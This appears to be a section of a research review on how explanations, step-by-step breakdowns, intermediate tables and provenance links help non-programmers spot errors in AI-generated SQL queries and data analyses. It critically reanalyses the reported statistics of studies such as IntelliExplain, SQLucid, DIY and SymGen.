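People could understand a paraphrase perfectly and still not notice that it differs from what they asked, so studies of comprehension are only indirect evidence about error detection. *MiXQL* (Schelhorn, Hohenloechter and Maedche, 2025) tested a system that explains SQL to non-technical users in more than one form. In a pilot study with 20 people, the explanations helped little with simple queries but substantially improved understanding of joins, aggregations and subqueries (queries nested inside other queries). This is encouraging because a plain paraphrase is most likely to mislead when a query contains joins. But the pilot measured comprehension, not whether people would reject more wrong queries or fewer right ones.

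*IntelliExplain* (Yan, LaToza and Yao, 2024) studies how people can correct a generated query through feedback. The system uses GPT-3.5 to write a query and then restate it as a question. If someone asks "What is the area code in which the most voters voted?" and the query returns a state, the restated question is about the state where the most voters cast their votes. The user can reply "Return an area code, not the state", and the model revises the query and restates it again.

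Yan and colleagues included the user's original question in the prompt for the restatement, so that the restatement would have a similar style and be easier to compare with the question. The restatement could then copy the question's meaning as well. This seldom happened in their tests, where the restatements matched the SQL for all ten queries in the user study and for 29 of another 30 that they inspected. All of these queries were wrong, so a restatement that echoed the question would not have matched the SQL.

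However, the error was visible in only five of the study's ten restatements, and in about half of the 29 faithful ones from the larger sample. Yan and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to fit complex logic into a short explanation. For example, the sales query might be restated as "What were total sales by region in January?", which is accurate and shows the month but omits the join.

The user study had 20 beginners, 18 of whom had no experience with databases. Ten used IntelliExplain and ten used ordinary GPT-3.5, which showed them the code and answered their questions about it. Each person got ten database questions, and the first query for each question was wrong.

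| | IntelliExplain | Ordinary GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Database questions ending with a correct query | 21.9% | 10.3% |
| Average time per database question | 90 seconds | 148 seconds |
| Python tasks ending with correct code | 51.7% | 26.4% |
| Average time per Python task | 153 seconds | 181 seconds |

The success rate for database questions doubled, but nearly four in five still ended without a correct query. Yan and colleagues report p = 0.043 for the difference, but a conventional two-sided test on their t statistic of 1.935, with ten people in each group, gives about 0.07, so the evidence is weaker than reported. The groups also differed in more than the explanation. Only IntelliExplain users saw the results of running the query, and its prompts guided the model in making corrections. All ten of its users said they relied on the explanations alone for SQL, so seeing the results is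 a less likely cause, but the guided corrections could easily have affected the success rate.

IntelliExplain users gave feedback at least once on 53% of the database questions, compared with 83% of the Python tasks, which suggests they may have had more trouble detecting errors in SQL. With Python, the system ran tests and told people when the code had failed, and seven of the ten started by looking at those results. With SQL, they had to notice the problem from the restated question. The Python explanations were also more detailed, so the gap can't be attributed to the tests alone.

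The 53% is close to the share of restatements that exposed an error. But every starting query was wrong, so the study could not measure how often people mistake a correct query for a wrong one. Without that false alarm rate, the 53% is hard to interpret as an error detection rate.

### Professionals paid to find mistakes

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested error detection more directly. They recruited ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience of programming or data science. Each one read eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data for a hypothetical TV company. A Llama 3.1 model had written and run the code, then explained its methods and results in prose. Virk and Liu hid the code and, where necessary, corrected the explanations to describe the code accurately and without unexplained jargon.

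The conditions strongly favored finding errors. Every task came with a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes, some of which may be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's methods in their own words before listing any shortcomings. They earned $8, with a $6 bonus for the three who did best.

Even so, they didn't find any flaw consistently. Only one person noticed many of the flaws on the list, and everyone missed some that could have led to bad business decisions. In one task, the AI looked for the conditions that would maximize sales but considered only values within the ranges already in the data. For example, it didn't test the effect of spending more on advertising than the company had before. All ten people missed this, although spotting it takes no statistical training.

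Participants found many valid problems, and about 72% of these involved technical content. They were much better at criticizing what the explanation contained than at noticing what it lacked. When the task was to add variables that would help predict sales, nobody named the ones the AI should have added but hadn't. Most people also missed that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored seasonal effects, which marketing professionals know well. The refunds in the sales example are the same kind of omission.

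#### Clearer steps and alternatives

Virk and Liu suspected that people overlooked the AI's decisions because they were hidden in long paragraphs, or because people couldn't think of alternatives. They ran a second survey with 18 new participants and new AI responses to the same eight tasks. Each participant saw four responses divided into clearly marked steps and four that also listed two alternatives for each step. For example, a step that compared two prediction models was followed by two other kinds of model, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. Nine people saw each combination of task and format.

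Showing the steps alone produced the clearest gain. In one task, the question was how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI tested only $1,000. Eight of nine people who saw only the steps noticed this, compared with five of ten who had read prose in the first survey and four of nine who saw the steps with alternatives.

These numbers are too small to establish even this gain. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p-values of about 0.14 for steps against prose and 0.13 for steps with and without alternatives. Virk and Liu singled out this flaw because the formatting made an unusually large difference to it, but in a long list of flaws, at least one will usually show a large difference by chance. The prose and the steps also came from different AI responses, read by different people. Marking out the steps may still plausibly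 help people see a simple mismatch between a range in the question and a single value in the answer. The January error is the same sort of mismatch.

Alternatives had mixed effects on the other tasks. In three of the eight, including the pricing task, people found more flaws when they saw only the steps. Virk and Liu think the alternatives in these tasks were technical and may have overwhelmed people, while the actual flaws were simpler. In four other tasks, people found by far the most flaws when they saw alternatives. Those flaws usually had little to do with the alternatives shown, so seeing alternatives may have encouraged people to think harder in general. In many cases, the alternatives made little difference even when they pointed directly at a shortcoming.

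Neither survey can show whether clearer steps help people tell flawed analyses from sound ones, because all the analyses had flaws. Some complaints were also mistaken. For example, one participant wanted to use more of the data for testing the model than for training it, the reverse of normal practice.

The results may also be a poor guide to how people read a short paraphrase of a query. Warnings and bonuses probably made participants more watchful than they would be at work. But their task was also much harder than comparing "January" with "first quarter", because they were judging statistical methods, where an analyst could always have done more, and had to come up with the flaws themselves.

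Several participants wanted to see something other than a description of methods. In one analysis, the AI reported a mean squared error of about 133,936,095 to show that one prediction model was better than another. Few managers could say whether this number, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual sales, is large. Its square root, about 11,600, would at least have been in the same units as sales. A chief marketing officer who read the analysis objected that there was "no data or illustration to back up the results".

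## Do step-by-step explanations and intermediate tables help people find wrong queries?

The manager can learn from a faithful paraphrase that the sales query drops orders with no matching customer, but has to look at data, such as an intermediate table, to see whether it dropped any. Several research systems therefore show data with each step of the explanation, and some also let people correct a step by rewriting it in English.

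### Splitting the sales query into steps

A SQL query begins with the columns to return, although the database computes them near the end. A step-by-step explanation follows the order of execution, starting with the tables and joins, then covering the filters, the grouping and the columns returned.

STEPS, the system presented in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), uses rules to explain a query step by step. It parses the query into a tree, finds the branch for each clause and translates it piece by piece, so that `SELECT` becomes "Return" and `ORDER BY` becomes "Sort the records based on". STEPS shows only text for each step. *SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) added a table that people can open by clicking the step's number.

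To make that table, SQLucid builds a temporary query from the chosen step and all the steps before it, then fills in whatever is missing. The first step of the sales query is the join. It doesn't specify any columns, so the temporary query asks for all of them:

```sql
SELECT *
FROM orders o
JOIN customers c ON o.customer = c.customer;
```

The orders table has five rows, but this query returns four:

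| Order | Customer | Month | Amount | Refunded | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Jan | 100 | no | North |
| 2 | A | Feb | 200 | no | North |
| 3 | B | Jan | 300 | no | South |
| 4 | C | Mar | 400 | yes | North |

The next temporary query adds the condition `WHERE o.month = 'Jan'`, which leaves two of the four rows, orders 1 and 3. The remaining steps group those rows by region and sum the amounts, giving North 100 and South 300.

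The first of these tables has evidence of all three errors. Order 5 is missing, the table includes February and March orders that the next step will remove, and the refund column has a "yes" beside order 4. Refunds weren't in the paraphrases, but requesting every column makes them visible. After the January filter, both remaining orders have "no" in that column, so a manager who opens only the second table would see no sign of the refund problem. Hiding unused columns to simplify the tables would remove that evidence from the first table too.

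The lost order is harder to see than it looks here. SQLucid describes joins with wording such as "Merge data in table flight and table travel", which doesn't suggest that rows could go missing. The merge is also the first step, so the manager has to look up the original table to see that there were five orders. A line such as "5 orders in, 4 out, 1 without a matching customer" would make the loss obvious even with five million orders.

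The designer would need to report unmatched and duplicated orders separately, because they can cancel out in the total number of rows. If the customer table listed B twice by mistake, order 3 would come out of the join twice. Five rows would go in and five would come out, even though one order had disappeared.

### A small sample or the whole database

*DIY* (2021) combined steps with data before *SQLucid* did. It introduced Debug-It-Yourself, a system that lets people without SQL expertise check and sometimes fix a generated query. The system links words in the question to parts of the query, explains the query in several forms and runs it on a small, relevant sample of the database. The sample has few enough rows that a person can work out the answer by hand and compare it with the system's answer.

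For the sales query, the links would connect "first quarter" to January and "sales" to the sum of the amounts. If a link is wrong, the user can choose a different column or value from a drop-down menu. But excluding refunds would require a new condition, which the user can't add from a menu that only replaces existing parts.

Twelve people took part in an exploratory study of DIY. According to Ipeirotis and Zheng, the participants checked queries by inspecting the steps and editing the sample data, although some struggled with the explanations of joins. The study reported no completion rates or times, as Tian and colleagues point out, so it shows how people might check a query but not how often they judge it correctly.

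The sample makes arithmetic easy but can leave out the rows that matter. A sample of the sales data would reveal the lost order only if it included an order whose customer has no region. If the sampling method favored orders that match a customer, the join would look harmless. Tian and colleagues report that some people in the DIY study, and in a later one by Ning and colleagues, were confused when results from the sample differed from results from the full database. Their system, SQLucid, therefore runs its temporary queries on the whole database. This gives the real intermediate results, but they may be far too long to read.

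SQLucid helps people navigate large tables by linking the explanation to the database. When someone points at a column name in a step, the system opens the right table and highlights the column. People then don't have to search for the column, and the link helps with unfamiliar names, but it doesn't draw attention to missing rows.

### Correcting a step in English

STEPS and SQLucid let people edit the explanation. The manager could change "Keep the records where month is January" to "Keep the records where month is between January and March", or add a step such as "Keep only orders that were not refunded". The system then rewrites only the affected part of the query.

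Rules handle the simplest edits, such as replacing one column name with another. For more complicated edits, a trained model turns the edited sentence into SQL, and more rules fit the new clause into the query, for example by adding a join if the clause needs another table. The model produced the right clause in 90.6% of test cases, so an edit can introduce a new error, and people need to read the revised explanation too.

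For example, one step asked for categories "where the total cost of therapy exceeds 1000", but the model filtered individual rows by cost instead of filtering categories by their total. Someone who read the new step quickly might not notice the difference between a cost above 1,000 and a total above 1,000.

Tian and colleagues tested how well editing works when a simulated user spots every error and describes the right correction. On one benchmark, accuracy rose from 57.6% to 97.9%, compared with about 64 to 65% for simulated users of two earlier systems. The test favored STEPS, because the researchers used the same tool to reword the simulated corrections and some of the model's training examples. The result still suggests that editing can repair most errors once someone has identified them, but the test did not measure whether people can identify them.

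#### Alice and the airports

*SQLucid* illustrates the process with Alice, an imaginary social scientist who asks which airport had the most flights to the most popular destination in the first quarter of 2022. The system makes the same mistake as in the sales example and includes only January flights. Alice notices this in the explanation, extends the period to March and adds a step for the year.

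Her other checks are less reassuring. She opens the joined table, picks a few rows and confirms that they match the original records. An inner join can pass this test even if it has dropped thousands of rows, because the remaining rows are still correct. To find a dropped row, she would have to start with the original records and look for one that is missing from the joined table.

Alice's date corrections also affect only the first half of the query, which finds the most popular destination. The second half counts flights to that destination from each airport, but it has no date condition, so it includes flights from every period in the database. If Alice wanted the airport with the most flights in the first quarter, which is a natural reading of her question, the answer may still be wrong. The example ends with her convinced that it is right. The steps she reads are clear, but she would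 have to notice that one is missing, which Virk and Liu's participants also found difficult.

### SQLucid against two older designs

Tian and colleagues compared SQLucid with DIY and a system called MISP. When the model has low confidence in part of a query, such as whether to use a particular column, MISP shows the user a question, and the answer guides the rest of the query writing. This can resolve uncertain choices, but it doesn't catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence, such as interpreting "first quarter" as January.

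The 30 participants were university students, half of whom had never used SQL. Each person used all three systems in random order and had ten minutes per system to work on eight tasks. The systems used the same text-to-SQL model, SmBoP, and had similar-looking screens.

| | SQLucid | DIY | MISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tasks completed, out of 8 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Tasks skipped | 4% | 10% | 19% |
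| First query correct | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| Accuracy on completed tasks | 85% | 67% | 56% |
| Mean confidence, out of 7 | 6.42 | 5.29 | 3.79 |

SQLucid's advantage is large. Roughly half of the first queries were right, so people couldn't assume that every query needed fixing. As a rough estimate, they noticed and repaired 71% of the wrong queries with SQLucid, 37% with DIY and 10% with MISP. This estimate is based on the accuracy in the table, and it assumes that the completed tasks had the same mix of right and wrong first queries as the rest and that nobody made a correct query wrong.

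Those percentages depend on both noticing errors and repairing them. A DIY user might notice a missing condition, find no way to add it, and either submit the query anyway or skip the task. In the second case the user has caught the error, but the accuracy figure excludes skipped tasks. The older systems might therefore be further behind in helping people repair errors than in helping people notice them.

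The accuracy figure also leaves out tasks that people didn't reach. Across all eight tasks, people correctly answered about 70% with SQLucid, 43% with DIY and 20% with MISP. The number of wrong answers differed less, at about one per session with SQLucid, 1.9 with DIY and 1.4 with MISP. MISP users submitted fewer wrong answers than DIY users because they finished so few tasks.

Tian and colleagues also broke down what happened after the first query. In 48% of SQLucid tasks, the query was correct and people didn't edit the explanation. In 47%, it was wrong and took an average of 1.8 edits to fix. In the other 5%, people rephrased the question or skipped the task. This breakdown is too coarse to give either an error detection rate or a false alarm rate. Taken literally, it would mean that nobody edited a correct query by mistake. It would also mean that people fixed every wrong query they edited,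 which is hard to reconcile with 15% of completed tasks ending wrong.

Mean confidence was higher for the systems with higher accuracy. This is better than a rise in confidence alone, but people rated their confidence only once per system, so we can't tell from the ratings whether they felt surer about their right answers than their wrong ones. *SQLucid* calls confidence a useful proxy for people's perception of accuracy, which is reasonable as long as perceived accuracy isn't treated as actual accuracy.

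All 30 participants chose SQLucid for their own work. Seven asked for confidence scores on individual steps so they would know where to look. In Rai and colleagues' experiment, a similar combination of steps, data and scores didn't visibly improve people's ability to tell correct queries from wrong ones.

#### Similar results without the tables

Tian and colleagues had already reported nearly the same result for STEPS, which had no intermediate tables, so at first glance the tables in SQLucid added nothing. Twenty-four people got 86% of their completed tasks right with STEPS, 68% with DIY and 57% with MISP.

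The two studies may share some data, though, so it is safer not to count the second as a replication of the first. In both, people completed an average of 5.4 tasks with DIY and 3.0 with MISP, sessions lasted an average of 79 minutes, and a participant labeled P12 made almost the same comment about learning SQL. Comparing 86% with 85% is also a poor way to test the intermediate tables, because that requires giving the same people SQLucid with and without the tables.

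### What the tables added

Tian and colleagues ran that test with eight new participants. Each person used four versions of SQLucid. One had only editable text explanations, one added highlighting in the database, one added intermediate tables, and the full version added both.

| Version | Average tasks completed, out of 8 | Accuracy on completed tasks | Total wrong answers submitted (own calculation) |
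|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 4.9 | 81.6% | about 7 |
| Text and highlighting | 5.5 | 83.1% | about 7 |
| Text and intermediate tables | 5.9 | 83.5% | about 8 |
| All features | 6.4 | 84.3% | about 8 |

People completed about 1.5 more tasks in ten minutes with the full version than with text alone, and the paper reports that completion differed significantly between versions (p = 0.02). Most of the additional answers were right, but people didn't submit fewer wrong answers, and accuracy rose by less than three percentage points.

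With the text explanations alone, participants were much more accurate than DIY or MISP users had been in the first study. The two studies had different participants, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that most of SQLucid's advantage came from its readable, editable steps and little from the tables.

Confidence differed far more clearly between versions (p = 1.3 × 10⁻¹²) and was highest with all the features. One participant said, "Intermediate results give me confidence about the final outcome." People also reported the least mental effort with the full version.

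The last of the paper's five p-values for performance, apparently the one for accuracy, is 0.012, but the reported averages and standard deviations can't produce a value that low. Even in the most favorable case, where the same people always did best, a standard repeated-measures test gives a p-value of about 0.6. The 0.012 could be a copying error, because the first study reports the same p-value for a different measure, the number of tasks people didn't reach.

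With eight people, chance could easily produce a small difference in accuracy or hide a large one. If people's scores with one version were unrelated to their scores with another, the 95% confidence interval for the full version's advantage over text would run from about −7 to +12 percentage points. That range includes both a modest loss and a gain large enough to matter in practice. On the same assumption, a study would need about 140 people to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of 2.7 points.

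The experiment provides much better evidence for greater confidence and speed than for better error detection, but it doesn't prove that tables only make people feel surer. Participants could also see which version had the most features, and they may have expected to feel more confident with it.

#### Where tables should matter most

An average over all tasks could hide a benefit of intermediate tables for particular errors. Tables should make little difference when a reader can spot the error in the text, such as a wrong month ("January"). They should help more with lost or duplicated rows, because the text describes an operation but not its effect on the data. The study didn't report results by type of error.

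Empty tables could also help people find wrong queries. If a filter looks for a value that doesn't occur in the data, the table for that step will have no rows. *SQLucid* reports that one of its authors tried 100 tasks to estimate the best an experienced user could do, and got 89% right. In one of the failures, the query looked for people whose citizenship was "French", but the database recorded it as "France". A filter like that would normally return no rows, so the table for that step should have been a warning. The author still got the answer wrong with the table one click away, which is a reason for the system to point out empty results itself.

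Participants in the first study opened intermediate results about 3.5 times per task, so the small difference in accuracy doesn't seem to come from people ignoring those results. They may have used the tables mainly to confirm that a step had worked, as Alice did. In that case, plausible rows could reassure someone who hadn't checked the assumption that was wrong.

### A comparison that found no benefit

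The repair experiment by Ning and colleagues was much less encouraging. Its participants ranged from people with no experience of SQL to fluent users. Each person had 45 minutes to correct as many faulty queries as possible and completed 22 on average. For each query, the researchers randomly assigned one of four kinds of support:

| Support | Share of queries corrected | Average time for a successful correction |
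|---|---|---|
| Direct SQL editing only | 0.55 | 110 seconds |
| Replica of DIY | 0.56 | 111 seconds |
| Query diagram | 0.60 | 116 seconds |
| Dialogue system (MISP) | 0.53 | 129 seconds |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.82). With about 143 attempts per condition, the margin of error for the difference between any two conditions is roughly 12 percentage points, and wider after accounting for repeated attempts by the same people. The study could therefore have missed a modest benefit, but probably not one as large as the 18-point gap between SQLucid and DIY.

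The query diagram came from SQLVis, which draws tables, columns and the relationships between them as a graph. It had the highest success rate, though its small lead over direct editing could be due to chance. Twelve of the 26 participants said it was effective for identifying errors. Ipeirotis and Zheng report that Leventidis and colleagues tested a related system, QueryVis, and found that people interpreted queries about 20% faster from diagrams than from SQL. There was weaker evidence that they made fewer mistakes. Diagrams can make complicated joins easier to follow, but a line between orders and customers looks the same whether the join keeps every order or loses half of them.

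People liked MISP least. It often misinterpreted their answers, and correcting one part of a query could break another. One participant asked it to change a column in the results and found that it had also changed a column in the join. It also didn't explain its revised queries, so people had to check each one from the beginning.

People viewed the DIY replica more favorably than its success rate would suggest. Thirteen ranked it the most useful of the four. Most thought it helped them identify errors, but half said it wasn't useful for repairing them. One person realized that something was wrong when a partial query returned an empty result. These opinions fit the idea that steps help people notice errors more than repair them, but the experiment didn't measure whether people noticed errors.

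#### What the participants knew

Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first published this user study in a conference paper. In both versions, participants started with a video on how to fix errors using each kind of support. Neither version reports whether the researchers told them that every query was wrong. After the video and a few faulty queries in a row, most people would have expected another error anyway. They still had to work out what was wrong, but they had little need to decide whether anything was wrong at all, as a manager would have to.

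The researchers also left out the queries that people skipped without changing, which made up less than 10% of the total. Some of those people may have given up, but others may have believed that a wrong query was right, a mistake that a study of error detection would need to count.

The study could also have understated the tools' benefits because the researchers counted an attempt as direct editing when participants ignored the tool and edited the SQL by hand. The most experienced participants used the DIY replica on only 53% of the queries where it was available, compared with 86% for novices, so this rule moved more of the experts' attempts into the comparison group. If experts were better at correcting SQL, this would have raised the success rate for direct editing.

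### Why the two studies differ

The results of Ning and colleagues and the SQLucid study are compatible. Ning and colleagues found that a replica of DIY was no better than editing SQL directly. In the SQLucid study, SQLucid was better than a DIY replica adapted from the same code, but nobody compared SQLucid with direct editing.

The different outcomes are best explained by how people could repair queries. In the experiment by Ning and colleagues, participants could always edit the SQL by hand, whichever tool they were using. DIY's menus could only replace parts of a query, so they added little for people who knew how to edit SQL. In the STEPS study, participants could see the SQL but not change it, and *SQLucid* describes its SQL display only as something to view. DIY and MISP users in those studies therefore seem to have had no way around the tools' limitations, whereas SQLucid users could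 add a missing condition in plain English.

This explanation also fits SQLucid's results for the hardest tasks. Each session included two of them, though people didn't always have time to try every task. On average, people solved 1.14 of the two with SQLucid, 0.35 with DIY and 0.12 with MISP. Complicated queries often need a new clause or several changes, the repairs that menus and yes-or-no questions handle worst. With SQLucid, people who had never used SQL completed almost as many tasks correctly as fluent users (5.4 and 5.9 out of eight).

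Every query was wrong in one study and about half were wrong in the other. This difference must also matter, but it is harder to say how much. When people already expect an error, a study has little chance of detecting whether a tool helps them recognize one. However, the SQLucid study didn't separate recognizing an error from repairing it, so SQLucid's advantage could come almost entirely from repair.

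Harder errors can't explain the difference between the two studies, although Ning and colleagues proposed them to explain their own result. Their user study took its faulty queries from three older models, including SmBoP, the model behind SQLucid. GPT-4's errors were included only in the later analysis of error types. Both studies took their tasks from the Spider benchmark, and SQLucid's included the "extra hard" category, which Ning and colleagues left out.

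It also matters who built the systems. Ning and colleagues compared tools designed by other people, while the SQLucid researchers compared their own system with replicas of its competitors. They gave the systems the same model and a similar appearance, which removes two obvious sources of unfairness, but participants could probably tell which system was new. Participants in the STEPS study got a six-minute tutorial for STEPS and a two-minute one for DIY. The longer tutorial covered STEPS's extra features, but it also gave participants more preparation.

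In all of these experiments, either the model was wrong about half the time or people saw only its failures. A current model would leave fewer errors to repair, so editable steps would save less work overall. People would have to find the occasional wrong query among many correct ones, and neither study shows how well step-by-step explanations help with that.

### People who can read the SQL

People who can read SQL may still need help finding wrong queries. In a study by Ipeirotis and Zheng, participants could read, edit and rerun every generated query but had no step-by-step explanation, and they submitted wrong answers more than half the time.

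Their 46% accuracy isn't comparable with SQLucid's 85% because it covers all 12 tasks, including any that a person didn't answer, and the questions came from a different benchmark. In one session, the system timed out on 11 of the 12 tasks. Without that session, accuracy rises to 50%, compared with 64% for people who wrote their own SQL, and the evidence for a difference is even weaker (p = 0.14). Every task came with a hint naming the relevant columns and operations, so people had less to interpret than they would at work.

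An earlier version of the paper reported higher accuracy with the assistant. The researchers later couldn't trace those figures to graded answers. They reran every submitted query, and the new results favored people who wrote SQL by hand. They also withdrew the original results on trust and workload because they had no data to support them. Anyone who cites the study for better accuracy or lower workload is relying on the withdrawn version.

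In recordings of 11 participants, people looked at table and column names on nearly every task, whether their final answer was right or wrong, so the wrong answers weren't simply due to a failure to check. Some also made their own intermediate results. One person disabled the outer part of a generated query to see what the inner part returned, a method that SQLucid automates.

Signs of confusion were more informative than signs of satisfaction about whether an answer was correct. People using the assistant reached a correct answer in 31% of the tasks where they expressed confusion, compared with 67% of other tasks. For people writing SQL by hand, the figures were 57% and 88%. Few people took part, and harder tasks probably caused both confusion and errors. Still, if this pattern holds, an interface that removes a person's confusion without fixing its cause could do harm. Step-by-step explanations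 make queries feel clearer, so researchers need to check that they don't also remove justified doubts.

Ipeirotis and Zheng propose planting wrong queries that run normally and counting how many of them people catch with the SQL visible or hidden. A similar experiment could test intermediate tables. Participants would see either text steps alone or text steps with tables, and would judge a mix of correct and incorrect queries before they could edit anything. Some of the incorrect queries should lose rows in a join, and others should have an obvious error in a filter. If tables show what the text leaves out, people who see them should catch more of the queries that lose rows without rejecting more of the correct ones.

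## Do links from answers and claims to table cells help?

Provenance links lead from a total or a written claim back to the table cells it is based on, whereas intermediate tables show the data at one point in a query. *Explaining Natural Language Query Results* (Deutch, Frost and Gilad, 2020) describes several ways to record where a result came from. One of the simplest is lineage, the set of input rows used to produce the result.

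Their own system keeps a more detailed record and turns it into a sentence. If someone asks for the organizations of authors who published in database conferences after 2005, a list of organizations doesn't show whether the query applied "after 2005" to the papers or to the year the conference began. The system explains one answer by naming an author at that organization, one of the author's papers, the conference and the year 2014, so a reader can see that the organization is listed because of a paper published after 2005.

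### Three levels of highlighting

Berant, Deutch and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts*, highlight cells in the table itself. One of their examples asks "Greece held its last Olympics in what year?" The table lists the year, country and city of each Games. The query finds the rows where the country is Greece and returns the highest year, 2004. The system sorts the cells into three nested sets, each of which contains the one before it:

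| Set | Cells in the Olympic example | Highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Cells the query outputs or aggregates | The years 1896 and 2004, with "MAX" added to the column heading | Colored |
| Cells the query examines as it runs | Those two years and the two cells that contain "Greece" | Framed |
| All cells in the columns it returns, aggregates or filters by | Every year and every country | Lit |

The year 1896 is in the innermost set because the query compares it with 2004. The city column is not highlighted because the query doesn't use it.

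Highlights can also separate two queries that return the same answer. Another question in the paper asks for the last year a soccer team was part of the USL A-League, using a table that includes these seasons:

| Year | League | Open Cup |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | USL A-League | Did not qualify |
| 2003 | USL A-League | Did not qualify |
| 2004 | USL A-League | 4th Round |
| 2005 | USL First Division | 4th Round |
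| 2006 | USL First Division | 3rd Round |

A correct query takes the latest year in which the league is "USL A-League". The system also generated a query that finds the team's best result in the Open Cup and takes the earliest year the team achieved it. Both return 2004. The rules above color 2002 to 2004 and frame the league names for the league query, but color 2004 and 2005 and frame the cup results for the cup query.

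Either query works for someone who wants the answer only once, but if the team reached the fifth round in a later season, the cup query would return that season instead. Berant and colleagues therefore count a query as correct only if it expresses the question. This requirement matters most for queries that people rerun as the data change. The figure for South in the original sales result was also correct only by luck.

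Sometimes different queries produce identical highlights. In a table of soccer players, "more than 4" games and "at least 5 and also less than 17" highlight the same cells. Berant and colleagues therefore show a paraphrase beside the table, which the reader needs to tell such queries apart.

For large tables, the system shows only about three rows, one from each level of highlighting. For a question about Madagascar's highest growth rate, it shows two rows for Madagascar, from different years, and one for Burkina Faso, whose rate is higher but doesn't count because the question is only about Madagascar. These rows explain the rule well, but they can't show whether the query treated thousands of others correctly.

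### Choosing one query out of seven

Berant and colleagues tested the explanations with 35 crowd workers, who each answered 20 questions about Wikipedia tables. For each question, a worker saw the seven top-ranked queries from the parser, the program that translates questions into queries. The queries appeared in random order, each with a paraphrase and highlights. The worker then picked the query that seemed correct or marked "None". Workers succeeded in 78.4% of cases, either by choosing a correct query or by recognizing that there wasn't one.

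The paper reports the numbers of correct queries below. The other two columns are calculated from those numbers and the 78.4% success rate:

| Who chooses the query | Correct query | Wrong query | No query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser alone | 260 (37.1%) | 440 | 0 |
| Worker | 312 (44.6%) | 71 to 122 | 266 to 317 |
| Hybrid of worker and parser | 341 (48.7%) | 359 | 0 |
| Someone who never makes a mistake | 392 (56%) | 0 | 308 |

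The ceiling is 56% because none of the seven candidates was right in the other 308 cases. The hybrid uses the worker's choice but falls back to the parser's top-ranked candidate when the worker marks "None".

The hybrid produces the most correct queries of any practical option, but it runs a query even when workers have recognized that all seven candidates are wrong. Workers did so in about 237 of the 308 cases without a correct candidate, an error detection rate of about 77%. Compared with leaving the choice to the worker, the hybrid gains 29 correct queries and adds at least 237 wrong ones. A manager who would rather have no sales figure than a wrong one should prefer the worker's choice.

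These results are encouraging for explanations in general, but they don't show how much the highlights contributed. Berant and colleagues say, without giving figures, that workers who saw only the formal queries failed to identify the correct ones. The task was also easier in one respect than checking a single answer, because workers could compare seven candidates side by side and see where they differed, while a manager with one paraphrase and one highlighted table has to think of the alternatives alone.

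A separate comparison of 20 workers isolated the highlights. Ten workers saw paraphrases with highlights and ten saw paraphrases only, and each group answered 20 questions:

| Explanation | Mean time | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 24.7 minutes | 20.7 | 17.5 to 35.4 |
| Paraphrase and highlights | 16.2 minutes | 16.6 | 6.5 to 22.5 |

Workers who saw highlights with the paraphrases were as accurate as those who saw paraphrases alone, but faster. Their mean time per question was about a third lower (49 seconds rather than 74), though their median was only a fifth lower, because a few very slow workers raised the mean for paraphrases alone. In the small test of SQLucid's highlighting, people also completed more tasks with highlights, and their accuracy changed little.

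### Links from written claims

An assistant that reports its results in sentences also needs links from its words to the table cells. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presents SymGen, a method in which the model creates these links as it writes. Wherever a value from the data belongs, the model writes a placeholder, such as `visitor.city` instead of "Portland" in a summary of a basketball game, and ordinary software then fills in the value. When a reader hovers over a number, the interface shows the name of its field and highlights that field in the table.

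If a model writes a placeholder instead of a number, it can't miscopy the number, but it can still choose the wrong field or make a false statement about the right number. For example, "Sales in North fell to 100" could link correctly to the 100 in a month when sales rose.

*The Data Says Otherwise* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents Aletheia, a prototype that checks claims in existing text. Aletheia uses a GPT model to work out which columns, filters and calculation each claim refers to. It then fetches the data, does the calculation and labels the claim accurate or inaccurate. Readers can inspect the evidence as a table or chart, along with the filters Aletheia applied.

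*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to scholarly text. The system splits an AI-written answer and its source papers into separate claims, then matches the two sets. Readers can see which claims in the answer have support, which lack it, and which relevant claims from the papers the answer left out. The study is only indirect evidence about tables because it used scholarly text, but it measured both people's trust and their behavior.

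The three user studies made different comparisons:

| System | Comparison | Accuracy | Time | Confidence or trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymGen | Links or no links | Equal | 1.98 or 2.50 minutes per summary | Confidence 4.63 or 4.44 out of 5 |
| Aletheia | Chart or table as evidence | 90.8% or 89.6% | 7.9 or 15.0 seconds per claim | More confidence with charts |
| PaperTrail | Matched claims or ordinary source links | Not measured | No comparison reported | Trust 3.68 or 4.22 out of 7 |

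#### Faster checks with the same accuracy

SymGen's study is the most direct test of links because people checked summaries both with and without them. Sixty people recruited online each checked four basketball summaries, two of which had links, against a table of statistics. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing an error, and people earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues created the errors by pointing one reference at a different field with a nearly identical value. In a practice example, the summary credits Stephen Curry with 38 points instead of 37, and the link shows that the 38 is his team's three-point shooting percentage. People found errors equally often with and without links, even though links should be ideal for catching this kind of mistake.

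The most likely reason is that everyone had the table and a financial incentive to use it. People without links could look up each number by hand, and one participant said this just took longer. Links might improve accuracy when lookups take so long that people would otherwise skip them, but the study didn't test that. It was also too small to rule out a modest difference, since only about 60 summaries in each condition contained an error.

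Confidence rose slightly with the links, and 72% of participants agreed that the links had made them more confident. The extra confidence didn't reflect better judgment, since participants accepted and rejected summaries as accurately without the links as with them. But the links cut the time they took by 20%, which helps anyone who has to check many reports.

#### Evidence that people don't examine

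The Aletheia study compared two forms of evidence, so it can't show whether evidence is better than none. Twenty participants judged 13 types of claims, and half the claims were accurate. Participants saw the AI's verdict, with a warning that the verdict could be wrong, before they saw the evidence, so it's hard to know how much of their 90% accuracy came from the evidence.

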